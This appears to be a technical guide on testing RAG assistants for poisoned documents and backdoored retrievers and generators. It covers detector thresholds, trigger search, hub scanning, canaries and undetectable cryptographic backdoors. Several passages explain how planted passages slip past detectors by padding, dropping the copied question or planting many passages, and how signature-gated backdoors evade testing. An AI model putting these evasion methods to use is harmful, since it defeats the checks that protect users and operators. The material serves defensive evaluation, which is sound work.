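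Suppose three poisoned passages score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and four genuine ones score between 0.02 and 0.20. The AUROC is 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses all three poisoned passages. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch them all without a false alarm.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found almost this pattern in their own detector. It at first caught every poisoned passage in a collection of medical documents. They then padded the poisoned passages with shuffled words from genuine documents until the lengths matched. The AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but the miss rate at the detector's threshold rose from 0 to 0.986. When they chose a threshold that flagged 5% of genuine passages, the miss rate was 0.321.

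The detector had learned to treat short passages as poisoned, so padding the poisoned passages pushed nearly all their scores below the threshold. Most were still higher than the scores of genuine passages, which is why the AUROC stayed high. In a follow-up experiment, removing length from the detector's inputs lowered the miss rate from 0.988 to 0.026. A different kind of model with the same inputs, including length, missed no poisoned passages, so the failure came from how this detector had learned to use them.

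Lowering a threshold also removes more genuine passages. If the retriever returns ten passages per question, a 5% false-positive rate removes an average of about one genuine passage for every two questions. In the same study, a re-implementation of TrustRAG's first filtering stage missed only 0.9% of poisoned passages in a financial collection, but it also removed 66.5% of the genuine ones. This result would look excellent if only the miss rate were reported. *GuardRAG* avoids this problem by reporting separate removal rates for poisoned and benign documents.

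An operating point can also fail when the attacker plants more passages. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for an unusual gap between the retrieval scores of the passages in the context. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it intercepted 59 of 60 target answers on HotpotQA when there was one poisoned passage per question. With five, it intercepted none of 96, because all five retrieved passages were planted and none stood out from the others. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46, so no other threshold would have made the detector work.

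### Clues in the test poison

A detector can do well because the test documents share a feature that a real attacker could easily leave out. The released PoisonedRAG code begins every planted passage with the target question, copied word for word. To test what happens without it, Kumar and Sahaym took the original attack's released passages for Natural Questions and deleted only the copied question.

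The main detector in the comparison was RAGuard, a published filter that looks for passages that are unusually similar to the question or whose two halves differ unusually in predictability. For reference, the researchers also built a trivial detector that does little more than check whether the passage contains the question.

| | Question copied into the passage | Copied question removed |
|---|---|---|
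| Planted passages still retrieved for their question | 99% | 93% |
| RAGuard: miss rate | 0.191 | 0.763 |
| RAGuard: false-positive rate | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| RAGuard: AUROC | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| Trivial detector: miss rate | 0.000 | 0.882 |

Deleting one sentence, the copied question, hardly affected retrieval but raised RAGuard's miss rate fourfold. Unlike padding the medical passages, this deletion also made RAGuard worse at ranking poisoned passages against genuine ones, so a new threshold would not help much. At a 5% false-positive rate, RAGuard would still miss 79.6% of poisoned passages. The trivial detector missed none when the copied question was present and flagged only 2.5% of genuine passages, so a good result on that test is not evidence that a detector is any more sophisticated.

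The released TrustRAG code relies on a different clue: its filter looks for passages that resemble one another. Because the attack plants five similar passages per question, the filter removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages with the copied question and 98.0% without it. In a second test, the filter received only the retriever's top five passages. With the copied question, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and the filter left the generator with no passages for 84 questions, which a removal rate would not show.

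Two measurements can expose such clues before anyone runs a detector. Containment is the share of planted documents that include their target question word for word. Length overlap is the share whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the genuine documents. If containment is 100%, or if the planted documents are all unusually short, the tester should add versions without that clue. For the payment suite, the tester would write some quarter-end memos that don't repeat the employee's question. The tester should then check that the edited versions are still retrieved, because a memo that no longer reaches the top-k shouldn't count as having evaded the detector.

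These clues are common in published work. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences. At least 8 used poison that contained the target question, and another 5 used poison with a telltale length or repeated text. Two more used poison without the copied question, and the remaining 6 could not be classified from the published material. Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold they used, so readers cannot tell how many genuine documents the defence removed.

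The study is small, covering four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with 40 evaluation questions each, one retriever and no reranker. Most of the poison came from templates that the researchers regenerated, and they tested their own re-implementation of RAGuard. Re-implementation can introduce large errors. In an earlier draft, a mistake in their version of another detector gave it a false-positive rate of 94.5% on medical documents, and the corrected rate is 3.5%. The two measurements also pointed in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. They can help flag problems with a test set, but cannot predict how a particular detector will perform.

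### The minimum report

The payment suite needs the following numbers even if the assistant has no special defence. All the values are invented, and the first four rows use the counts from the earlier example.

| Number to report | Payment assistant |
|---|---|
| Attack runs, and how many ended in an error | 180 runs, 0 errors |
| Planted passage reached the generator | 20 of 180 |
| Intended harm occurred, given that it did | 8 of 20 |
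| Both happened | 8 of 180 |
| Same harm in near-miss runs and in clean runs | 2 of 180; 0 of 90 |
| Correct answers in clean runs | 84 of 90 |
| Attack answers the scorer could not decide | 2 of 180 |
| Scorer's agreement with a person on a random sample | 47 of 50 |

The report should give counts as well as percentages, because 8 of 20 and 800 of 2,000 are both 40%. With two answers undecided, the end-to-end result is between 8 and 10 successes out of 180. The report should also state the scoring rule and what counted as retrieval, and the tester should keep the full answers so that others can rescore them.

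To evaluate a defence, the team needs to report results for all four matched conditions on the same questions, including how many harmful answers the defence prevented and how many it introduced. For a detector, the team also needs to report the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold the company will use, the AUROC if the detector produces a score, and the number of questions it leaves without any passages. To compare two detectors, the team should set both to the same false-positive rate, such as 5%, and compare their miss rates.

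A complete report also gives the number of planted documents per question, their containment and their length overlap. If the tester also ran versions without an obvious clue, the report shows those results beside the original results, with the share of edited documents that the retriever still returned.

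## Can testing find a trigger that someone else planted?

A developer who plants a canary knows which question will set it off, but an attacker's trigger could be almost any phrase, and a tester can't try them all. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model's vocabulary at up to 150,000 tokens, which gives more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. A tester therefore needs a clue, such as a trusted model that disagrees with the suspect one, a fragment of the trigger that produces some of its effect, or a document that is retrieved suspiciously often.

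### Comparing a suspect retriever with a trusted one

Differential testing means giving two systems the same inputs and examining where their outputs differ. For a retriever, the tester indexes the same documents twice, once with the suspect model and once with a trusted one, such as the public base model the supplier fine-tuned. The tester then runs thousands of varied queries through both and inspects the largest differences in ranking.

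A passage that moves from second place to first matters more than one that moves from 200th to 100th, so it makes sense to compare the inverse of the ranks:

g(q, d) = 1/rank_S(d; q) − 1/rank_T(d; q),

where S is the suspect retriever and T the trusted one. The first move scores 0.5 and the second 0.005.

The retriever in this example favours the old edition of the finance manual whenever a question contains "urgent". The table shows invented ranks for a passage from that edition.

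| Question | Trusted rank | Suspect rank | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon do we pay a supplier invoice? | 14 | 12 | 0.01 |
| How soon do we pay an urgent supplier invoice? | 11 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Who approves an invoice above €5,000? | 9 | 10 | −0.01 |
| Who approves an urgent invoice above €5,000? | 8 | 2 | 0.38 |
| When do staff claim travel expenses? | 40 | 31 | 0.01 |
| When do staff claim urgent travel expenses? | 35 | 3 | 0.30 |

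When the tester sorts the questions by g, the three that contain "urgent" come first. The tester didn't have to suspect that word in advance, but did have to include it in some questions.

Retrievers that haven't been tampered with also rank passages differently from one another, and fine-tuning on finance questions should change how finance passages rank. One large change is therefore weak evidence of a planted trigger. A word or passage that recurs across unrelated questions near the top of the list is more suspicious, and the tester can check a suspected word by repeating those questions with and without it.

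This kind of test is quick because it doesn't require generating or grading answers. If each search takes 10 milliseconds, adding each of 30,000 common words to five questions takes about 25 minutes per retriever. That would probably expose a trigger that is a single word from the list, but trying every pair of those words would take about 260 days.

The comparison fails if the trusted retriever learned from the same poisoned data, since both may then make the same mistake. It also misses a false memo whose wording makes it rank highly under both retrievers, and any backdoor in the generator.

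### Comparing two generators

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* applies the same idea to generators, but compares their internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trained copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The score for a new prompt x is the remaining mismatch, added up over the layers:

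s(x) = Σ ‖h_l^T(x) − h_l^S(x)‖,

where h_l^S(x) and h_l^T(x) are the activations of the suspect and the trained copy at layer l. The tester reads the prompts with the highest scores and looks for a common theme.

When the score compared only the direction of the activations, triggered prompts for the Harry Potter backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed code word, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. The near-miss figures matter more in practice because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a test prompt.

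The researchers also measured how well the ten highest-scoring groups of prompts pointed to the hidden behaviour, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores for eight backdoored generators ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. A company that tested a narrower set, such as only invoice questions, might do much worse.

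This method needs the weights of both models, so it doesn't work on a generator that the company can reach only through a supplier's interface. It also finds only the general topic of a trigger, such as Harry Potter, rather than the exact condition that activates it.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. The program looks for a short piece of text t that, when placed before ordinary questions, changes the suspect model's output much more than the trusted model's:

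t* = the t that maximises (1/n) Σ [δ_S(qᵢ, t) − δ_T(qᵢ, t)],

where δ_S(qᵢ, t) is the change in the suspect's output when t is added to the i-th question, and δ_T(qᵢ, t) is the change in the trusted model's output. The second term removes text that would affect any model. "Answer in French" changes both outputs a great deal, so the difference is small. For a retriever, δ could be the distance between the question's embeddings with and without t. For a classifier, a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels, it could be the change in the label probabilities.

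The TrojAI programme tested inversion on many kinds of model, though its teams often had no trusted copy and used other objectives. Its final report (Reese and colleagues, January 2026) lists results from 17 rounds. The AUROC here measures how well a method separates backdoored models from clean ones.

| Kind of model | Rounds | Lowest and highest AUROC among the listed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
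| Text models for tasks such as sentiment and question answering | 5 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity models | 2 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

None of these rounds tested a retriever. The method made a large difference within a round. In one early image round, the best team scored 0.93 and the worst scored 0.61.

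One of the two teams with a perfect score on generators (language models) used BAIT, a method that reconstructs the attacker's planted reply instead of the trigger. A generator trained to give a fixed reply tends to continue that reply once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues with the same text after many different prompts. In a wider trial with 125 language models, it averaged an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for the trigger and reply together.

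BAIT suits an attack that always produces the same sentence. The RAGLeak generator outputs whichever documents the retriever returns, so BAIT would probably find no fixed reply to reconstruct. The models in the TrojAI round used random sentences of 5 to 20 words as both triggers and replies. This helps explain why Reese and colleagues report a perfect score but still call large language models an unsolved security problem. They warn that a trigger could also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and that inversion usually assumes a small, consistent trigger.

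A search can find a trigger even if nobody tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural Trojans", shortcuts learned from ordinary training data that an attacker could exploit like planted triggers. The company would want to know about either kind, but only a planted trigger is a reason to accuse the supplier.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner finds candidate triggers by extracting training examples that the generator has memorised and looking for recurring pieces of text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft evaluated it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It works mainly on fixed triggers, offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context. Its premise also held up poorly on the Harry Potter backdoor.

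The same analysis describes probes that use a generator's activations to detect when it is about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 0.99 in controlled models. The probes worked without advance knowledge of the trigger. Before release, though, testers would still need a test question that contains the trigger, because without it there is no misbehaviour to detect.

### What happens without a trusted model

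The company may have no clean model to compare with. Li and colleagues designed *CSO-LLM* for this situation, using language models as classifiers and a small set of clean examples. In one experiment, a model that labels film reviews had been trained to answer "positive" whenever a review came with the phrase "Tell me seriously". A search for words that push negative reviews towards "positive" mostly found words that are already positive, such as "effective". The trigger word "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000 tokens.

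The researchers therefore penalised words that changed the model's internal state in the same direction as genuine positive reviews do. This raised "seriously" to second place. The full search keeps the 20 best single tokens, tries adding another token to each, keeps the 20 best combinations, and repeats until the score stops improving much.

On a classifier with seven topics, the search identified 38 of 40 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. For the models poisoned with "Tell me seriously", the search recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens.

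PICCOLO, an inversion method from TrojAI, identified 1 of the same 40 poisoned models, although Reese and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.9 for it on 3,839 text models. Li and colleagues ran PICCOLO as a competitor to their own method, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The difference still suggests that a scanner's past results may not carry over to a new task.

The search took 1,400 minutes, almost a day, for one small model with two labels, and it takes longer with more labels. A faster version took 20 minutes but could only detect a backdoor, not recover its trigger. For one model family, the researchers tried only English-text tokens because they expected an attacker to avoid other scripts, which stand out in an English-language task. That choice would presumably exclude the emoji that activates RAGLeak. The researchers leave models that write free text, such as the payment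 assistant's generator, to future work.

A successful search may return something other than the attacker's exact phrase. In an earlier version of *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) recovered "Tell me seriously" as the top candidate for one poisoned classifier, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". Any phrase that activates the backdoor is enough to reject the model, but blocking only that phrase would not make the model safe, since other words may also activate it.

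Li and colleagues choose the search settings by making ten clean variants of the suspect model and ten with a backdoor they planted themselves, then picking the settings that best separate the two groups. These variants serve as positive and negative controls, much like a deliberately altered retriever and its benign twin.

### Confirming a suspicion is easier than finding a trigger

Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, studied generators that ignore any text between two particular markers. A tester who knows the markers can detect this backdoor by putting eight facts between them and asking about each one. An unaltered model answered all eight correctly, while a backdoored one answered none.

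A tester who has only a list of suspected triggers can still find the real one by searching. Russinovich tested 192 candidate pairs of markers on five backdoored models and measured each model's attention to the text between the markers, relative to the text just before. The true pair ranked as the most suspicious on every model. On one model, it scored 0.395, while the next most suspicious pair scored 1.43 and the median was 2.00. The original model scored 1.74 on the true pair, so the low score came from the altered weights, not the markers themselves.

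Without a list, Russinovich started from random or similar-looking markers and changed them step by step, keeping each improvement. This greedy search never recovered the true pair. Lower scores meant more suspicious markers, and searches from random starts got stuck at scores 2.4 to 5,700 times higher than the true pair's.

This is because the score hardly changes until the candidate is close to the true markers. Li and colleagues had more success with a greedy search because "seriously" had an effect without the rest of its phrase, so the search could build on it. A greedy search can't build up a trigger this way if its parts have no effect on their own, as would be the case for some of the paired triggers in TrojAI.

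Attackers can also weaken the signals that detectors rely on, so a scanner's results on known backdoors may overstate how well it would detect backdoors designed to evade it.

These methods work better with a good list of candidate triggers. For the payment assistant, the list could include markers from the company's document templates, supplier names, common phrasings, symbols and terms from the supplier's training data. To check that the ranking works, the team can plant a trigger in a model itself and add that trigger to the list. The list can be long, since screening 10,000 candidates is far easier than searching quadrillions, but the methods will still miss any trigger that isn't on it.

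### Looking for documents that appear too often

Index scanning looks for suspicious documents without guessing a trigger. It relies on the hub rate, the share of test queries for which a document is among the results:

h(d) = (number of test queries q with d in R(q; D)) / (number of test queries).

Each query returns k passages, so the average hub rate in an index of N passages is k/N. For an assistant with 10,000 passages and k = 5, that is 0.05%. A hub is a document whose rate is far above normal for the index. Some hubs arise naturally, and an attacker can create others to show the same text to as many users as possible.

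*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents HubScan, an open-source scanner. It runs a large set of queries and counts how often each document appears in the results, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It then calculates how far each count is above the median, using a measure of spread that a few extreme documents hardly affect.

The scanner also checks whether the queries that return a document cover unrelated topics. A popular page about invoices should appear mostly for questions about invoices, whereas a document planted to reach everybody also appears for questions about travel and holidays. Another check repeats the searches with slightly altered query embeddings to see whether the document still appears.

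The researchers planted ten hubs in each of two image collections, which held about 5,000 items each. An alert budget is the share of items that a person will review. With a budget of 0.2%, or ten items, the scanner caught nine of the ten hubs in each collection. With 0.4%, it caught all ten, but half of the items for review were genuine. In a collection of financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted ones.

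The same 0.2% budget means reviewing 2,000 passages in an index of 1 million, perhaps to find one planted document. Habler and colleagues suggest adding a fixed score threshold. When they scanned 1 million web passages with no planted hubs, none of the passages on the review list scored above 10, while the planted hubs in their other tests scored 13 to 17. Those hubs came from different and much smaller collections, so a team should check the threshold with planted documents in its own index.

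A high hub rate alone does not prove an attack. Chang, Habler and Narajala, writing for Cisco, recommend checking a flagged document for malicious content.

An attacker can also target a single subject, such as payments. Another test included ten hubs of this kind and 15 harmless documents that were popular across all subjects. When the scanner used queries on every subject, the harmless documents filled the few top results that a reviewer could read, so the scan found none of the ten hubs. The scanner found all ten when it used only queries from the targeted subject. The first scan had an AUROC of 0.995, so it is another example of a detector that ranks well but fails at the operating point.

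### Why a rare trigger is the opposite of a hub

A document tied to a rare trigger appears in almost no results. If 1 query in 10,000 mentions quarter-end and the false memo appears only for those queries, its hub rate is 0.01%. That is a fifth of the average in the 10,000-passage index, so the scan would show that the memo is retrieved unusually rarely. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with low hub rates may escape detection.

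Scanning within one subject can still miss the memo. Suppose payment questions draw on 500 passages and 1 in 500 of these questions mentions quarter-end. The memo's hub rate is 0.2%, below the passages' average of 1%, so it does not stand out. Its rate rises to 100% if the tester scans only questions that mention quarter-end, but only someone who already suspects that phrase would do so.

The choice of queries can make this worse. In the researchers' tests, half the queries were the embeddings of random items in the collection and half were the centres of groups of similar items. None had to resemble a question a user would type. Adding real questions from the assistant's logs would help find common triggers, but would hardly help find one that only the attacker uses.

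Some conditional attacks affect search results even when the trigger is absent. In the Pavia Cathedral experiment, the compromised retrievers returned the cathedral document in 1.8% to 2.7% of searches without the word "author". In an index like the payment assistant's, that would be at least 36 times the average hub rate. A scan might well flag the document, and the tester could then compare the suspect retriever with a trusted one on the questions that returned it.

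## What does a clean result prove?

Suppose the payment assistant passes every test. None of the planted memos changed an answer, and the search for unknown triggers found nothing. What the company can truthfully claim depends on which cases it tested and how it chose them.

### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

If a planted memo makes the assistant promise payment on the day of arrival, and the answer returns to 30 days when the tester removes the memo, then planted text can change the assistant's answers. One such failure is enough to show this weakness, even if the assistant passes a thousand other questions, as long as the tester can reproduce it and an attacker could realistically get the access it needed. The failure does not show how often attackers would succeed or whether anybody has already tried.

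Even a perfect score means only that the system blocked the tested patterns on that run, according to the *raginject* documentation. In the project's own benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted 81% of the 52 planted instructions with no defence, and all of them once the developers added a defensive prompt. This is good evidence that the prompt helped against those instructions. But the tool passed each document straight to the generator, so the benchmark did not test retrieval.

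The same caution applies to a model that passes after a repair. Reese and colleagues conclude that the repairs tried in TrojAI can reduce the threat from a known backdoor, but that defenders cannot be certain the model is completely clean.

### The rule of three

When the test questions are a random sample, a pass supports a numerical claim. Let p be the share of all questions on which the assistant fails. The probability that n independent questions all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

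(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a test runs n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a good approximation when n is above 30. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 20 failures a day for an assistant that answers 2,000 questions a day.

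The trials also have to be independent, and those in the payment suite are not. Its 180 attack runs use only 12 planted texts, 15 runs for each. If none of the runs succeeded, the rule of three would give a limit of 1.7%. But if the 15 runs of each text tend to pass or fail together, there are only about 12 independent results, and the exact formula gives a limit of 22%. Even that limit applies only to texts like the ones this tester writes.

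Failures that the scorer misses also raise the limit. If the scorer detects a share s of real failures, the limit after n clean trials is about 3/(s × n). With a scorer that detects 80% of them, 300 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.25%.

### When an attacker chose the trigger

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the average failure rate over the questions that the tester sampled from, and a rare trigger hardly affects that average. A backdoor that always works, but only on 1 question in 10,000, gives an average failure rate of 0.01%. This is a hundred times below the 1% limit from 300 clean trials, so a clean result doesn't rule out such a backdoor.

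An attacker cares about r, the failure rate when the trigger is present. A test without the trigger gives no information about r. Drawing more questions from the same source may not help, because an attacker can choose a phrase that ordinary users never type.

The rule works again once the tester knows which trigger to include in the questions. If a suspect memo is in the index and the tester asks 300 varied questions that all mention quarter-end, with no failures, the 95% limit on r for that phrase and that memo is about 1%. The tester can set such a limit only for triggers that are on the test list.

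### Counting the combinations that a test covers

A simple count shows how little of the space a large test can cover. Suppose the trigger is any two words that appear in the same question, in either order. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains

30,000 × 29,999 / 2 ≈ 450 million

unordered pairs. A question with 12 distinct words contains 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so 3,000 questions cover at most 198,000 pairs, or about 0.04% of the total. The real figure would be lower, because common pairs such as "how" and "pay" appear in question after question. Covering every pair once would take at least 6.8 million questions.

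The same 3,000 questions have room for 36,000 words, so in principle they could include every single-word trigger in the vocabulary, but they would cover at most 0.000015% of the three-word combinations.

Knowing which triggers are likely increases the share of trigger pairs a tester can cover far more than adding questions does. Suppose the tester lists 200 supplier names, dates and phrases that an attacker might use. These form only 19,900 pairs. A question that includes four of the listed items covers six pairs, so 3,000 carefully arranged questions can cover at most 18,000 pairs, or about 90%.

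A test can include a pair of terms and still miss a trigger that depends on them. Four unusual terms in one question may change its embedding so much that the retriever no longer returns the poisoned document, so the tester should repeat some of the pairs in ordinary questions without the other two terms. The test may also miss a trigger that depends on word order or an earlier message.

The value of a clean result depends on the chance that the test would have caught a backdoor if there were one. Call that chance c, and let b be the company's estimate, before testing, of the chance that a backdoor exists. After a clean result, the chance becomes

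b(1 − c) / (1 − bc).

Suppose b is 10% and the trigger is equally likely to be any pair of words. The 3,000 ordinary questions catch it at most 0.04% of the time, so a clean result lowers the chance from 10% to 9.996%. Suppose instead that the company thinks there is an 80% chance that both parts of the trigger are on its list. With 90% of the listed pairs covered, c could be as high as 0.72, in which case a clean result lowers the chance to about 3%. Nobody can measure b precisely, and the 80% is also a judgement, but the comparison shows why a shorter test aimed at likely triggers can lower the chance far more than a long test of ordinary questions.

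### Canaries as seeded faults

Planting canaries is one way to estimate c. Software testers have used the same idea, called error seeding, since the 1970s. Somebody adds known bugs to a program, and the share that the testers find indicates how many real bugs they have probably missed.

Suppose a colleague plants 20 canary triggers in staging copies of the payment assistant, and the tests catch 18. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but 20 is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

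[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of canaries and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.9 and n = 20, it runs from about 70% to 97%. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give an impossible upper limit of 103%.

Ordinary error seeding estimates the total number of real bugs by dividing the number found by the detection rate. If the tests had also found 9 real problems, the estimate would be 9/0.9 = 10, leaving one undiscovered. But if they found no real problems, the estimate is zero whether they caught 18 canaries or 2. After a clean result, it is more useful to calculate the chance that the tests would miss a fault if one existed. At a detection rate of 90%, they would miss a single fault 10% of the time. At 70%, the bottom of the interval, they would miss it 30% of the time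 and miss both of two independent faults 9% of the time.

The overall rate may also hide a weak spot. Suppose the tests caught all 16 canaries that used a phrase or supplier's name, but only 2 of the 4 that depended on an earlier message. The total is still 18 of 20, but an attacker who used an earlier message would have roughly an even chance of escaping detection. With only four such canaries, the interval runs from 15% to 85%, so the company should plant more of them before relying on that detection rate.

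### Do planted faults resemble hidden ones?

These percentages apply to hidden faults only if those faults are about as hard to detect as the planted ones.

The best argument for this assumption comes from mutation testing. Software makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and counts how many of the altered copies the tests detect. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) relies on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests able to detect small faults will also detect larger and more complex ones. If so, the number of undetected changes correlates closely with the number of real defects left in the program. This supports using canaries to compare two versions of a test suite, since the version that misses fewer canaries probably misses fewer hidden faults too.

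That argument depends on making every small change to a program. Twenty canaries are far from exhaustive, and it isn't clear what "every small change" would mean for a knowledge base or a model with billations of weights. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) questions how anyone could ensure that faults injected into a neural network are as hard to detect as its true faults. It also says the assumptions of mutation testing are unlikely to hold in computer vision.

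Planted faults can easily make a test look more effective than it is, as an experiment with a simulated self-driving car shows. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), about a third of the runs had an accident even without a planted fault, so the researchers used only faults whose effects stood out. Random testing found all of these, so a more sophisticated method could hardly do better. Some faults also appeared to have been found only because an unrelated accident happened in the same run. A unique canary code largely prevents that kind of mistake, but a canary whose only effect is a wrong payment period does not.

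*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of fault injection in cloud software, warns that a fault useful for testing may not represent the faults left in a production system. Whether it does depends on the kind of change, its location, the conditions that activate it, the context and how the system fails. A team can check its canaries against these factors. If all 20 canaries are one-sentence instructions in memos, they don't represent a backdoored retriever or a false memo that contains no instruction.

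Unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, an attacker may be trying to hide the problem from the tests. If the attacker can guess what the canaries look like, the hidden trigger will probably be harder to detect than they are, so the canary detection rate is better read as an optimistic estimate. The estimate becomes less optimistic if somebody who has not seen the tests designs the canaries to evade detection.

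### Backdoors that no amount of querying can find

Some backdoors are effectively impossible to detect through queries. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past customers, but the firm could still sell customers a way to alter the last digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan.

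The construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anybody can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier h to make a backdoored classifier h̃, which works as follows:

1. The classifier treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
2. If the signature is not valid for the message, h̃ gives the same output as h.
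3. If the signature is valid, h̃ gives the output that the attacker wants.

To find an input where the two classifiers differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor of this kind for any training procedure. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes that they do. Under that assumption, every efficient testing program A that can only query the model satisfies

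|Pr(A flags h) − Pr(A flags h̃)| ≤ a negligible amount,

where "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of n, a security setting that the attacker can increase. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Comparing the suspect model with a trusted one does not help, because the result holds even if the tester can query the original classifier. Seeing earlier attacks doesn't help a tester make new triggers, because each message needs its own signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build the network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, does not change it.

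A tester who can read the weights has a better chance of finding a backdoor. The researchers did not try to hide the signature checker from someone inspecting the model, although that person still could not find a working trigger without the key. They also constructed backdoors that are undetectable even with full access to the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features. In these constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proofs rely on more specific assumptions about the difficulty of certain lattice and statistical problems, and nobody has extended them to the large models used in RAG systems.

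#### Does the result apply to a retriever?

The formal definitions cover models that output a class or a single number, whereas an embedding model outputs a long list of numbers. The signature construction probably carries over to a retriever, though this is an inference and not part of the theorem. An attacker could put a signature checker beside the embedding model. The altered retriever would then output the normal embedding unless the question contained a valid signature, in which case it would output one close to the embedding of the attacker's chosen document. A tester who compared the retriever's results with the original's on a billion questions would find no difference unless one of them contained a valid signature.

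The attacker would need control over the retriever's weights or code. Neural networks can in principle do the necessary calculation, and other researchers have built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The trigger would probably be a long string of random-looking characters. An employee would never type it by accident, but an outsider with access to the assistant could paste it in. A filter for strange input might block it, and the retrieval log would record it.

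The theorem does not cover a false memo in a knowledge base with a trusted retriever. The company can read all its documents, so it does not have to find the memo through queries.

#### Backdoors installed through training data

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a model learns from labelled examples, where the attacker's secret rule enters training only through the labels. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in the same way.

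Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the trigger was a secret condition on those numbers. When the condition depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models told triggered inputs from normal ones with 86% to 94% accuracy. The defender's models, trained on the same amount of data, reached 85% to 93%. When the condition combined all 16 numbers with a secret key, both sets of models did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

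The proof assumes that the defender has the model's weights and representative examples of the trigger. A company with a clean test result has no such examples, so the proof does not strengthen that result. It is more useful after an incident, when the company may have enough examples to work out the rule. In one experiment, the defender obtained examples by running PICCOLO, the trigger-search method from TrojAI, on the backdoored model. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings and mostly failed when it was ten. The search was also given the reply the attacker wanted, which a tester usually does not know.

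Where the company gets its retriever therefore matters. If it downloads finished weights, the supplier could have planted a cryptographic backdoor in them. If it trains the retriever itself, with trusted code and its own random numbers, an attacker who controls only the labels cannot plant that kind of backdoor. An ordinary backdoor is still possible in both cases.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

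A clean run is more informative if the tester records how close each question came to producing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate it by asking the question many times, or calculate it from the model's token probabilities if the unwanted answer is a fixed phrase.

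The researchers then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in the test to larger numbers of questions. Let Q(n) be the threshold probability that only 1 question in n exceeds. They convert it to a score, −log(−log Q(n)), and assume that for large n this score rises in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest-scoring questions and extend it.

Suppose a tester asks the payment assistant 1,000 questions and never receives the answer "on the day of arrival". Based on the token probabilities, the chance of that answer is above one in a million for 1 question in 100, and above one in 10,000 for 1 question in 1,000. Extending the line through these two invented points gives the following forecast.

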